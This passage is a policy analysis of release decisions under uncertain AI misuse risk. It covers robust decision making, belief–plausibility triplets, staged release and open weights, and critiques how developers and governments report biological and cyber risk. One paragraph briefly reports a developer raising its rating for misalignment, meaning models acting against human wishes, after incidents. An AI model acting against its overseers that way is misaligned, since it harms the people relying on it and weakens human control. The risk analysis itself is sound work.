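Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed a method that searches the whole range of possibilities. Lempert, Popper and Bankes designed *robust decision making* for "deep uncertainty", where analysts don't know, or the parties can't agree on, how the world works, how probable its possible states are, or how to value the outcomes. They define a robust strategy as one that performs reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures. The analysis has roughly these steps:

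1. List the available actions, the uncertain factors, the measures of success and the possible relationships between them.
2. Use a computer to generate hundreds to millions of plausible futures.
3. Calculate the regret of each strategy in each future.
4. Search for the futures in which a promising strategy does badly.
5. Revise the strategy to deal with those futures, and repeat.

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes a climate policy study in which Robalino and Lempert compared carbon taxes, subsidies for energy-saving technology and a combination of the two across 1,611 sets of assumptions. They then mapped which probabilities would favour each policy. The combination did better than a tax alone when both high climate damage and departures from standard economic assumptions about learning and returns to scale were at least moderately likely. A developer could make the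 same kind of map for release conditions.

The method works well for finding weaknesses, but it is less clear how to use it to choose when every strategy does badly in at least one future. One answer is to count the futures in which each strategy is acceptable. In the access example, suppose that any regret up to $12 billion is acceptable. Public access is then acceptable in two of the three cases, while vetted access and internal use are each acceptable in one, so public access looks most robust.

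If the analyst replaces the high-harm case with three cases of $490 billion, $500 billion and $510 billion, the risk is essentially unchanged, but internal use now passes in three cases out of five, public access in two and vetted access in one. Internal use looks most robust because the analyst described the same danger in finer detail.

This illustrates Mogensen and Thorstad's main objection. Counting futures requires a measure of how much weight each one gets, and that measure behaves like a probability distribution. The method therefore seems to rely on the probabilities that its supporters say are unavailable. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that an analyst who counts probability distributions instead might have a defence, because there may be no single correct distribution among them. They find the objection harder to escape for futures, since exactly one will turn out to be real.

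Lempert and colleagues also advise analysts to err on the side of including implausible futures, because leaving one out could hide a fatal weakness. That is sensible when searching for weaknesses, but it makes any later count of futures less meaningful.

The objection doesn't apply if one option is acceptable in every case. If the limit on regret is $20 billion, vetted access passes in all three original cases and all five finer ones, so how the analyst divides the futures makes no difference. The most useful lesson a developer can take from robust decision making is probably to look for such an option before arguing about probabilities.

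Mogensen and Thorstad also give a reason to count how often a policy is acceptable instead of how often it is best. They compare each plausible probability distribution to a voter. If each voter names only a favourite, two similar policies split their supporters and an unpopular rival can win. Letting voters approve every acceptable option prevents this. A developer that lists several versions of vetted access would face the same problem if it counted only how often each version came first.

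### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, offers a way to report how much of an estimate rests on evidence. His brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, covers catastrophic AI risk in general. He argues that a single probability mixes randomness with ignorance, and that ignorance dominates most questions about AI catastrophes. (Cyber intrusions are a partial exception, because they are common enough for statistics.)

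Lohn explains the idea with a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank.

- *Belief* is the strength of the evidence for an outcome. One side out of six definitely has a star, so the Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, or 17%.
- *Plausibility* is what remains after removing the evidence against it. Two sides are definitely blank, so the Plausibility is 4/6, or 67%.
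- A probability estimate might be 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star.

An expert's view then becomes three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the outcome will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For the die they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is the first number, and Plausibility is Belief plus ignorance. To turn the three numbers into a probability, Lohn divides the first by the sum of the first two, which gives 1/3 for the die.

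The same probability can come from very different states of knowledge. A 25% estimate could mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], from someone who knows everything relevant, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], from someone who knows almost nothing. Lohn cites a study in which one group put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% and a sceptical group put it at 0.1%. The two groups could agree on the evidence for a catastrophe, with a Belief of 0.05% each, and disagree only on the evidence against it and on how much they don't know.

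The benefit to a decision-maker depends on where the switching values lie. In all three triplets in the next table, the high-harm case of the access example has a 10% probability.

| Triplet for the high-harm case | Belief | Plausibility | Best option by expected value between those two figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.10, 0.90, 0] | 10% | 10% | Vetted |
| [0.08, 0.72, 0.20] | 8% | 28% | Vetted throughout |
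| [0.02, 0.18, 0.80] | 2% | 82% | Public, vetted or internal, depending on the value |

Vetted access is best between 3.1% and 70%, so a developer with either of the top two triplets can choose it without knowing the exact probability. A developer with the bottom triplet has very little evidence for its 10% estimate, and any of the options could be best. The table treats Belief and Plausibility as the lower and upper limits of the probability. Lohn warns that this isn't always right, especially when the estimate combines conflicting sources.

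The extra information takes little effort to collect. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers are still guesses, though, and experts have had more practice at giving probabilities than at rating evidence this way.

Combining experts' views is harder. Two experts might be 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If they assign the rest to ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and their Plausibility is 100%. If they instead assign the rest to no catastrophe happening, the result depends on how the analyst handles the conflict between them. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales what is left, which gives 4.2% for both Belief and Plausibility. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility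 of 32%.

Both rules assume that the experts contribute independent evidence. Lohn suggests a form of averaging called logarithmic pooling for experts who judged the same evidence. That would suit Righetti's reviewers better, since they had all read his draft. Lohn acknowledges that having several techniques with "strange and varied outcomes" is an important shortcoming.

### Why a choice still needs weights or a rule

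A Bayesian, who represents all uncertainty with probabilities, can accept everything in a triplet and still object that it doesn't settle what to do. A developer must choose a form of access, and the choice reveals how much weight it gives to each case. If it values a dollar of benefit and a dollar of harm equally, choosing public release over vetted access makes sense only if the chance of the high-harm case is below 3.1%, and choosing internal use over vetted access only if that chance is above 70%. A developer that follows maximin is still making an implicit probability judgement, because it acts as if the worst case were more likely than not.

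The philosopher John Broome, quoted by Mogensen and Thorstad, makes a similar case about climate policy. He accepts that the evidence doesn't determine the probabilities, but still recommends using expected value and doing "your best with probabilities and values".

Turning ignorance into a probability also takes a convention. Lohn's formula leaves ignorance out, so it turns [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], where 0.996 is the ignorance, into 25%. Dividing the ignorance equally between the two outcomes would give almost 50%, and neither figure comes from evidence about catastrophes.

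Schwartz and colleagues would reply that this supports their view, because a calculation based on invented probabilities may be self-deceptive. That danger is real, since a best guess can make an option look excellent when equally defensible probabilities would make it look disastrous. In the access example, a developer that guessed 2% for the high-harm case would choose public release and expect to gain $43 billion a year, but at 20% the same choice would lose about $46 billion.

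One compromise is to keep a range of weights and choose the option with the highest minimum expected net benefit across that range. If the developer thinks that any chance from 2% to 20% is defensible, the minimums are −$46 billion for public access, $29 billion for vetted access and $5 billion for internal use, so the method selects vetted access. If the range is 2% to 82%, the minimum for vetted access falls to about −$1 billion, and the method selects internal use. This method is less extreme than maximin, but Mogensen and Thorstad object that the choice still depends entirely on the most pessimistic distribution.

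The Bayesian reply seems right that a decision-maker can't avoid using weights, but accepting this doesn't mean trusting a single set. A developer can calculate expected net benefit with its best weights, find the weights at which the choice changes, and ask whether informed people would defend weights beyond that point. If they would, the developer should choose its decision rule before seeing which option the rule favours, for the same reason that it should write down a range before calculating a switching value.

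### Precaution and its costs

Precaution means choosing the more restrictive option when the evidence can't rule out serious harm. Some AI companies already do something similar when they treat a model as having crossed a capability threshold because they can't show that it hasn't. The usual justification is that an overly strict developer loses some benefits but can relax later, while an overly lax one may cause deaths, which can't be undone.

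How much precaution is justified depends on what each added restriction costs and how much harm it prevents. In the access example, moving from public to vetted access gives up $20 billion of benefits a year and prevents about $51 billion of expected harm. Moving from vetted to internal use gives up another $35 billion and prevents less than $6 billion. The second step costs about six times what it saves, but someone who says only that precaution favours "more restriction" would recommend both.

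Benefits are easy to undervalue because the people who miss out on them are hard to identify. Some benefits also reduce the kind of risk being estimated, as when defenders use the model to fix software flaws.

Such defensive uses can reverse even a maximin choice. Suppose that in the high-harm case other developers' models will cause $200 billion of damage whatever this developer does, and that the $40 billion of benefits from vetted access leaves out any help to defenders against that damage. Internal use is then $15 billion better than vetted access. If defenders with vetted access could prevent more than $15 billion of the damage, or 7.5%, vetted access would have the better worst case.

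This argument holds only if defenders act on what they learn, and some can do so much faster than others. A company can often patch software in days, whereas defences against a new pathogen may need laboratories, factories and public health services. The argument is also much stronger for giving defenders access first than for giving everyone access at once.

### Staged release and open weights

All these rules treat the release as a single choice, but a developer that can widen or withdraw access later doesn't have to decide everything at once. Lempert and colleagues found that robust strategies are often adaptive, meaning they change as information arrives. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) gives the example of a "safety valve" in climate policy, which ensures that emissions fall but keeps the cost from getting too high. For an AI model, the equivalent would be a trigger,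 set before launch, for narrowing or ending access.

Suppose the access example runs for ten years, the yearly figures stay the same, and the developer learns the true case after one year. It then switches to public access in the low-harm and medium-harm cases and to internal use in the high-harm case. The expected net benefit of each later year is:

(0.3 × 59) + (0.6 × 50) + (0.1 × 5) = $48.2 billion

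| Plan | Expected net benefit over ten years |
|---|---|
| Open weights | $37 billion |
| Vetted access throughout | $344 billion |
| Public API for a year, then the best option | $438 billion |
| Vetted access for a year, then the best option | $468 billion |

Open weights and the public API have the same yearly figures here, which favours open weights because Anterola and colleagues give them twice the API's exposure. Almost all of the gap between $37 billion and $438 billion comes from being able to withdraw access. Starting with vetted access adds another $31 billion because the developer learns the answer while exposed to a tenth of the harm.

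Withdrawing access, however quickly, doesn't reverse harm that has already happened, such as an epidemic that an API caused in its first month. This is another reason to begin with the narrower form of access.

The calculation also assumes that a year of vetted access would show for certain whether the high-harm case is true. Suppose instead that the year would reveal a true high-harm case only half the time and would never raise a false alarm. After a year without an alarm, the chance of that case falls from 10% to 5.3%. This is still above the 3.1% switching value, so the developer should keep access vetted. A year without an alarm would justify public release only if the year had at least a 71% chance of revealing the high-harm case if it were true.

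For biological risk, a year may fall far short of that, because building a weapon can take several years. Vetting also excludes many of the people whose behaviour the developer most needs to learn about. A staged release therefore needs both time and tests that could reveal the danger, such as controlled trials and attempts to get past the checks. Gathering more evidence is better than deciding now if the evidence could change the decision and the expected benefit of a better decision exceeds the cost of the study plus the losses to the developer and the public from waiting.

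Releasing a model's weights openly rules out most of this. Once people have downloaded the model, they can copy it, run it on their own computers and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies or make anyone install a correction. The developer therefore has to get the decision right the first time. The same permanence also benefits users, because nobody can later raise the price or cut off a researcher.

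In the one-year comparison, public release beat vetted access if the chance of the high-harm case was below 3.1%. Over ten years, open weights beat a staged release only if that chance was below about 0.3%. To justify open weights, the developer would need evidence that the chance is below that threshold, and an estimate that spans several orders of magnitude will rarely provide it.

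## How AI developers have reported uncertain misuse risk

AI developers usually report misuse risk in words, either by stating whether a model has crossed a capability threshold or by rating the risk as "low" or "very low". A developer that can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold may treat it as if it had and apply the matching safeguards. This is a *precautionary classification*. It lets the developer act early, but outsiders don't learn how likely the model is to be dangerous or what result would have changed the decision.

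### Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with the safeguards of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It called this a "precautionary decision" because it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model could significantly help people with a basic technical education to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The model's system card, a document that developers publish with a new model, described a trial in which participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic estimated that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk and that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. The result was just within the acceptable range, but Anthropic still applied the safeguards.

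The error in a single score was enough to move the result from clearly acceptable to clearly unacceptable, which supports that choice. Each score had a margin of error of plus or minus 13 percentage points. If the internet-only group's true score was 12% instead of 25%, the ratio rises to 5.3, which is above the upper limit, and if it was 38%, the ratio falls to 1.7.

Anthropic said it had derived the limits of 2.8 and 5 from expected deaths, using assumptions about things like the number of attacks attempted each year, and that the limits depended heavily on those assumptions. It did not publish the calculation or the number of deaths it considered acceptable, so readers could not check how it had arrived at the limits.

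The risk remaining after the safeguards was also hard to estimate. In its report on the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic said they were weaker against attackers who needed only a little guidance from the model. It believed such threats were less likely than those it had focused on, but acknowledged that it was uncertain about this.

OpenAI treated GPT-5 similarly in August 2025. Its criterion for "High" biological capability was whether the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5 could do this, but it classified the reasoning version as High and turned on the safeguards.

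Decisions like these imply a probability, even if nobody publishes one. Suppose a developer thinks that leaving a dangerous model unprotected is k times as bad as restricting a harmless one. It should add the safeguards if the chance that the model is dangerous is above:

1 ÷ (1 + k)

The developer should act on any chance above about 5% if k is 20, or above 33% if k is 2. Someone who reads only that the developer couldn't rule out the danger can't tell whether it thought the chance was 6% or 60%. That matters when the developer later considers relaxing the safeguards, because one reassuring study might be enough if the chance was 6% but not if it was 60%.

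### Anthropic's verdicts on CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers helping people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons. CB-2 covers novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company rated the catastrophic risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible".

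Anthropic treats its strongest models as having crossed the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2. For CB-1, it applies safeguards because it can't show that a model is below the threshold, so a weak test leads to more caution. For CB-2, it judges from the evidence that a model probably hasn't reached the threshold, so a weak test can lead to false reassurance. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 (2026), Anthropic conceded that it is hard to be confident about whether a model has reached the threshold, and a yes-or-no verdict can't express how confident the company is.

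*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence on a later model, agrees that the model probably has not crossed CB-2, but the reviewers are concerned that little evidence supports the verdict. It depends mostly on the judgments of experts, possibly fewer than ten, about the model's strategic advice, ideas and technical guidance. Only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. Two experts did the chemical tests for the earlier Mythos Preview, according to *Section 2* of the unofficial summary.

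The reviewers also suspect that one of the automated tests understated the model's ability. In a task on modelling and designing RNA sequences, human participants had up to two or three hours, while the model had a two-hour limit and an allowance of one million tokens (units of text the model processes). The reviewers estimate that the humans received 2 to 10 times as many resources as the model. They recommend giving the model a larger allowance or showing how its score changes as the allowance grows. If the score is still rising when the allowance runs out, the result is only a lower bound on the model's ability and can't support a verdict of "not crossed".

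The wording of CB-2 has changed too. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the threshold used to cover models that can "significantly help" threat actors. It now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That sounds like a model over the earlier threshold, but under the new wording Anthropic's models may give significant help and still count as below it.

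The new wording may describe the danger better, because a model helps a team that already has experts less than one that couldn't otherwise find them. But readers comparing the verdicts over time can't tell how much of the reassurance comes from the models and how much from the new definition. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, Zvi Mowshowitz says he expects developers to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, though he would rather they honoured it.

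Anthropic judged its strongest models to be below the CB-2 threshold, but it still put strict filters on biological requests to them.

### The range in the August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic publishes periodic Risk Reports that rate the danger from its models as a whole. In its 14 August 2026 report, it rated the risks from both known and novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty about novel weapons, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The report's chapter on novel weapons seems to be the closest any developer has come to publishing a numerical range for misuse risk.

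Mowshowitz relays three estimates from it. A given threat actor has a 1% to 10% chance of attempting to develop such a weapon, an attempt has a 1% to 10% chance of succeeding, and the weapon then has a 5% to 20% chance per decade of being used, deliberately or by accident. Anthropic put the high end of its overall estimates at 1 in 50 per decade and cited others as low as 1 in 20,000. Multiplying the three factors gives exactly those figures if there are ten threat actors, though the number of actors is an inference.

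| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one actor makes an attempt | 1% | 10% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1% | 10% |
| Chance of use per decade, after success | 5% | 20% |
| Chance per decade, one actor | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Chance per decade, ten actors | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 50 |

This 400-fold range is too wide because it comes from multiplying all the factors' low ends together and all their high ends together. If the factors are independent and their ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, the triangle rule narrows the range to about 34-fold, from 1 in 5,900 to 1 in 170 per decade. The median is 1 in 1,000, the mean is about 1 in 560, and Anthropic's high-end figure of 1 in 50 is at roughly the 99.7th percentile.

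Mowshowitz doubts that the factors are independent. He thinks large states would be much more likely to make an attempt if they expected it to succeed, so the first two factors would rise together. He also considers 5% to 20% far too low for the chance of use, especially by accident, and asks how many threat actors there are.

A rough conversion to dollars shows why the last question matters. Anthropic wrote that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean "hundreds of billions of dollars" in expected damage. If that means $200 billion, the event would cost $20 trillion. Anthropic expects a novel weapon could do at least ten times as much damage. On the same assumption, that would be at least $200 trillion, more than the world produces in a year.

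| Chance per decade | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 (Anthropic's low figure) | $1 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 (median) | $20 billion |
| 1 in 560 (mean) | $36 billion |
| 1 in 50 (Anthropic's high figure) | $400 billion |

The median and the mean are below a limit of $100 billion a year, but Anthropic's high figure is above it. The mean would reach the limit if there were 28 threat actors instead of ten. Whether "low" is a fair description therefore depends partly on a number that readers have to work out themselves. The three factors also don't separate the risk that Anthropic's models add from the risk that would exist without them, so they can't be compared directly with a limit on marginal risk.

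### When a rating changes

In its first Risk Report, in February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from chemical and biological weapons as very low. In August it revised the February rating to low because of a gap in its safeguards, according to The Next Web. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. The fault also turned off the logging that would have drawn attention to the traffic.

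Anthropic then had another of its models search the affected exchanges for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmful and legitimate uses.

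That finding is only mildly reassuring, because Righetti's estimate of how many people are willing to attack implies that 50,000 randomly chosen people would almost certainly include no attackers, with or without filters. The larger concern is an attacker who deliberately takes such a job, which Anthropic acknowledged was probably possible before April 2026.

In its February rating, since revised, Anthropic assumed that the safeguards covered all the relevant traffic and hadn't considered the contractor platforms. An uncertainty range based on the same assumption would also have been wrong, unless the analyst had included some chance of an unknown gap. Anthropic now says that finding this gap makes similar ones more likely.

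A risk rating can also rise either because the central estimate rose or because the range of plausible estimates widened. In August, Anthropic raised its separate rating for misalignment, the danger that its models act against human wishes, from "very low" to "low". It said that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that recent incidents had made it less certain. Anthropic again attributes the rating to "our increased uncertainty" in the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. A reader who sees only the word "low" can't tell which change occurred. The two call for different responses, since more testing can narrow the range but can't by itself make a model safer.

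The rating words have no published numerical definitions, so even a mistake is hard to spot. In June 2026 Anthropic corrected the misalignment rating in the summary of the Mythos 5 card from "low" to "very low", to match a later section. Either word would have seemed plausible to an outsider. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report's chapter on a different risk, automated research and development, and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" rating for that risk.

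Records of misuse might eventually help to define such ratings. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological ones. But according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Anthropic couldn't determine whether the biological research was legitimate, and stopped it because missing a real attack could be so serious. That may be the right policy for closing accounts, but an analyst estimating how many people attempt an attack could count anywhere from none to all of the blocked cases.

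### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

Anterola and colleagues quote OpenAI's two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

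On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) also mentions the warning. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model. Two days later, it began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. It planned to give only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber capabilities.

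The early warning let OpenAI tighten its controls more than three weeks before it reached a firm conclusion. A developer that waited for proof would have kept a possibly Critical model under weaker protection during those weeks.

Readers can learn much less from the two labels about how the evidence changed. The chance that Astra was over the threshold might have risen from 80% in August to 95% in September, or from 10% to 95%. The threshold also leaves room for judgement, because it doesn't specify how many systems count as "many". Two people looking at the same test results could disagree about the label if one thinks three systems are enough and the other thinks thirty are needed.

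The Critical label is also not enough to judge whether the release was sound. As in the earlier example of vetted access, that depends on how much harm is still possible through the restricted version and whether the restrictions work.

Anthropic's policy has no equivalent threshold at which cyber test results would require more safeguards. An earlier version put off deciding where to set one, and the February 2026 version dropped the category, as Anterola and colleagues point out. Anthropic still runs cyber tests, and describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it has released. Mowshowitz understands the argument that cyberattacks alone aren't catastrophic enough to include, but thinks the company needs to deal with them in practice. The estimate of $67.9 billion a year in added harm from public access to a model like Mythos Preview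 supports his view, though it is rough.

### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" below each of its main thresholds. If a model reaches the alert threshold, the company considers it possible that a model in the near future will reach the main one. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyber risk but not the main threshold. That November it reported the same for Gemini 3 Pro, and found that the model had not reached the main threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

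An alert threshold gives readers more information than a yes-or-no verdict, because a model that has passed it is closer to changing the decision than one that hasn't. But it doesn't show how close the model is. The company's cyber threshold also refers to expected harm, which tests of hacking skill don't measure.

### Whether developers should publish numbers

Verbal findings don't suggest more precision than the evidence supports, and a developer can act on them before it has worked out a probability. People can also repeat a published figure without its caveats. "1 in 50 per decade" sounds like a measurement, but in Anthropic's report it is the product of a few rough guesses.

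Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more fundamental objection to numbers in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay from 2024 that they reposted in 2026. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways:

- *Induction* uses the record of similar past events, as car insurers do.
- *Deduction* uses a reliable model of how the event happens, as astronomers can for asteroid impacts.
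- *Subjective estimation* relies on the forecaster's judgement.

They think the first two can't be used to estimate the risk of human extinction from AI, because nothing like it has happened and no theory describes it well enough. That leaves guesswork that looks like measurement. Governments owe the public an explanation for burdensome policies, such as restrictions on open models, and they can't base that explanation on a guess.

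Narayanan and Kapoor criticize forecasts of existential risk, but they say that quantitative forecasts are good in general and may help companies make private decisions. Their argument applies only partly to misuse risk, because analysts have data on some of the factors behind ransomware and even behind biological attacks by individuals. Novel weapons are closest to the case they describe, and are also the subject of the only developer range discussed above.

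But the objection also applies to ratings in words. A developer that rates a risk as "low" still had to judge how likely attacks are and how much harm they would do. Replacing the number with an adjective leaves that judgement just as unsupported and makes it harder to examine. Narayanan and Kapoor want to see an explanation, which is a good reason to publish the factors behind a figure along with their sources.

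Anthropic's August report gave three separate probabilities, so Mowshowitz could say in his response which ones he thought were too low and why. If Anthropic had only called the risk "low", he could have disputed that word but little else. Righetti likewise argues that quantitative estimates reflect the overall uncertainty better and show which premises experts disagree about.

The main risk is that developers choose their numbers to suit a decision they have already made, as Koessler and colleagues warned. Publishing a range doesn't prevent that, but it lets outsiders see which input would have to change. A verbal rating gives a motivated developer even more freedom to fit the estimate to the decision.

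Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the evidence matters more than the headline claim. She works with METR and writes about the risk that humanity loses control of AI, but much of her argument also applies to misuse. She says companies' current safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. She wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that readers can form their own views instead of trusting someone else's judgement. Competitors could then copy methods that work, independent scientists could join the debate over standards, and the public could see which evaluators are competent.

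Her proposal is harder to apply to biological risk because some of the evidence could help an attacker. But a developer could publish much of what readers need without describing how to make anything dangerous. It could report the number of experts it consulted, the spread of their answers, the margin of error on a trial and the result that would have changed its decision.

The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 recommend that when evidence has to stay secret, an outside assessor should get access to all the non-public data and be allowed to publish conclusions. They cite as a model the biosecurity organisation SecureBio's assessment of a recent Anthropic Risk Report. Anthropic gave outsiders a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to test for other risks, such as autonomous behaviour, but disclosed no such testing for chemical and biological weapons. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an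 external review of its Risk Reports, but had not requested one for the August report when it was published.

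## How government reports have presented wide risk ranges

Government reports on AI misuse give many figures for what models can do but very few for the harm that might follow. Readers usually have to estimate the risk themselves before they can compare it with a limit. Governments have been more willing to publish estimates for other rare disasters. In 1975 the United States published probabilities for reactor accidents that would kill thousands of people, though reviewers later found that it had greatly understated their uncertainty.

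### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises the evidence on AI risks for policymakers, with advice from a panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies. Its section on biological and chemical weapons gives no probability of an attack or expected number of deaths. It states that "substantial uncertainty remains" about how much AI raises the overall risk.

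The figures that government reports do give measure ability or access. For example, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures, and only 3% of 375 biological AI tools in one survey had any safeguards.

Bengio and colleagues say the main gap in the evidence is how AI ability translates into risk. Trials that compare people with and without AI help are rare and expensive, and a realistic one might break national security laws or weapons treaties. Researchers instead test harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, and it is unclear whether the results overstate or understate the risk. Experts also disagree about whether AI mainly helps beginners or people who already have the skills. In Righetti's model, the first group is about 20 million graduates and the second is about 150,000 biologists, so the answer could change an estimate a lot.

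For each type of cyber threat, Bengio and colleagues describe the recent trend, the confirmed uses of AI, and how far AI might explain the trend. The last two differ because criminals may use AI in attacks they would have carried out anyway. For data and credential theft, Bengio and colleagues cite an 87% rise in ransomware attacks on industrial firms in one year, but judge that AI's contribution to the trend appears limited and is "likely secondary to other factors".

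That wording covers a wide range. If cyber damage rose by $100 billion in a year, AI would be a secondary factor whether it caused $1 billion of the rise or $40 billion. A limit of $10 billion would fall between the two.

The international report leaves out risk probabilities, but it includes forecasts of AI capabilities, made with the Forecasting Research Institute, and four scenarios for progress to 2030 that range from stagnation to acceleration. An international report can therefore present wide ranges. There is still a fair case for leaving the probabilities out, because a large international group can probably agree more easily on a description of the evidence.

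The section on biological risk omits the results of the institute's own survey on human-caused epidemics. Printing them beside other estimates, each with its range, would have shown policymakers how far apart the estimates were.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarises two years of British government tests of leading AI models. In a press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the government said the institute had put "hard numbers" behind a speculative debate. These numbers measure what the models can do. For example, Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AI makes non-experts almost five times more likely to write a workable laboratory plan for recreating a virus than the internet alone does.

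A reader can't compare that ratio with a limit on harm, because it leaves out the starting rate and covers only one step of an attack. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 15% to 75% are both fivefold. If would-be attackers usually fail at planning, better plans could raise the risk nearly fivefold, but if they usually fail at another step, better plans add very little risk.

This limits how people can use the figure, but it is not a criticism of the tests. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the aim as a clear picture of what AI systems can and cannot do.

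### The UK National Risk Register

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious dangers to the country. It covers 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. Officials score the impact and likelihood of each from 1 to 5, as the government explains in *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

AI misuse has no score of its own. The government treats AI as a *chronic risk*, a long-term challenge like climate change, and assesses such risks by a separate method. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026) told Parliament that the 2025 register also treated AI this way, in answer to a question about scenarios in which humans lose control of AI.

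AI still affects the scores indirectly, because officials must consider how chronic risks could worsen sudden events such as cyberattacks. The 2026 register has new scenarios for cyberattacks on water supplies, digital infrastructure and police systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. But a single score for a cyberattack combines AI's contribution with everything else, so nobody can work out AI's marginal risk from it.

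#### How a band absorbs a range

The boundaries between the likelihood scores are 0.2%, 1%, 5% and 25%. Each is five times the one before, so the bands between them are equally wide on a logarithmic scale. This suits uncertain estimates because officials only have to find the right fivefold band. A range narrower than fivefold may fit inside a single band, while a tenfold range covers two or three and a hundredfold range covers three or four. Ranges that extend into the open-ended top or bottom band may cover fewer.

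Righetti puts the annual probability of an AI-assisted epidemic between 0.15% and 13%. The UK government assesses malicious risks over two years, and over that period his range becomes about 0.3% to 24%, with a central estimate of 2%. His figures are worldwide, but an epidemic that started elsewhere could reach the UK. The last column of the table assumes that his distribution is lognormal.

| Score | Likelihood over two years | Probability that the true risk is in this band |
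|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 4% |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | 26% |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | 45% |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | 22% |
| 5 | Above 25% | 3% |

The government's chart gives each risk a single position. Righetti's central estimate would put this risk in band 3, although the true risk more likely than not belongs in a different band.

A small change in risk can also change the score when a larger one doesn't. A risk that quadruples from 1.1% to 4.4% keeps a score of 3, while a risk that rises from 0.9% to 1.1% goes from 2 to 3. Righetti's central estimate of the probability of an epidemic without AI is 0.3% over two years, which scores 2. The sevenfold increase he estimates with AI therefore adds one point.

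The bottom band can cover an even wider range because it has no lower limit. Anthropic's estimates for novel weapons ran from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Estimates up to about 1 in 100 per decade are below 0.2% over two years, so they score 1. Under the rough dollar conversion used earlier, a score of 1 would cover expected damage from $1 billion to $200 billion a year. A reader who saw only the score could not tell whether expected damage was above or below a limit of $100 billion.

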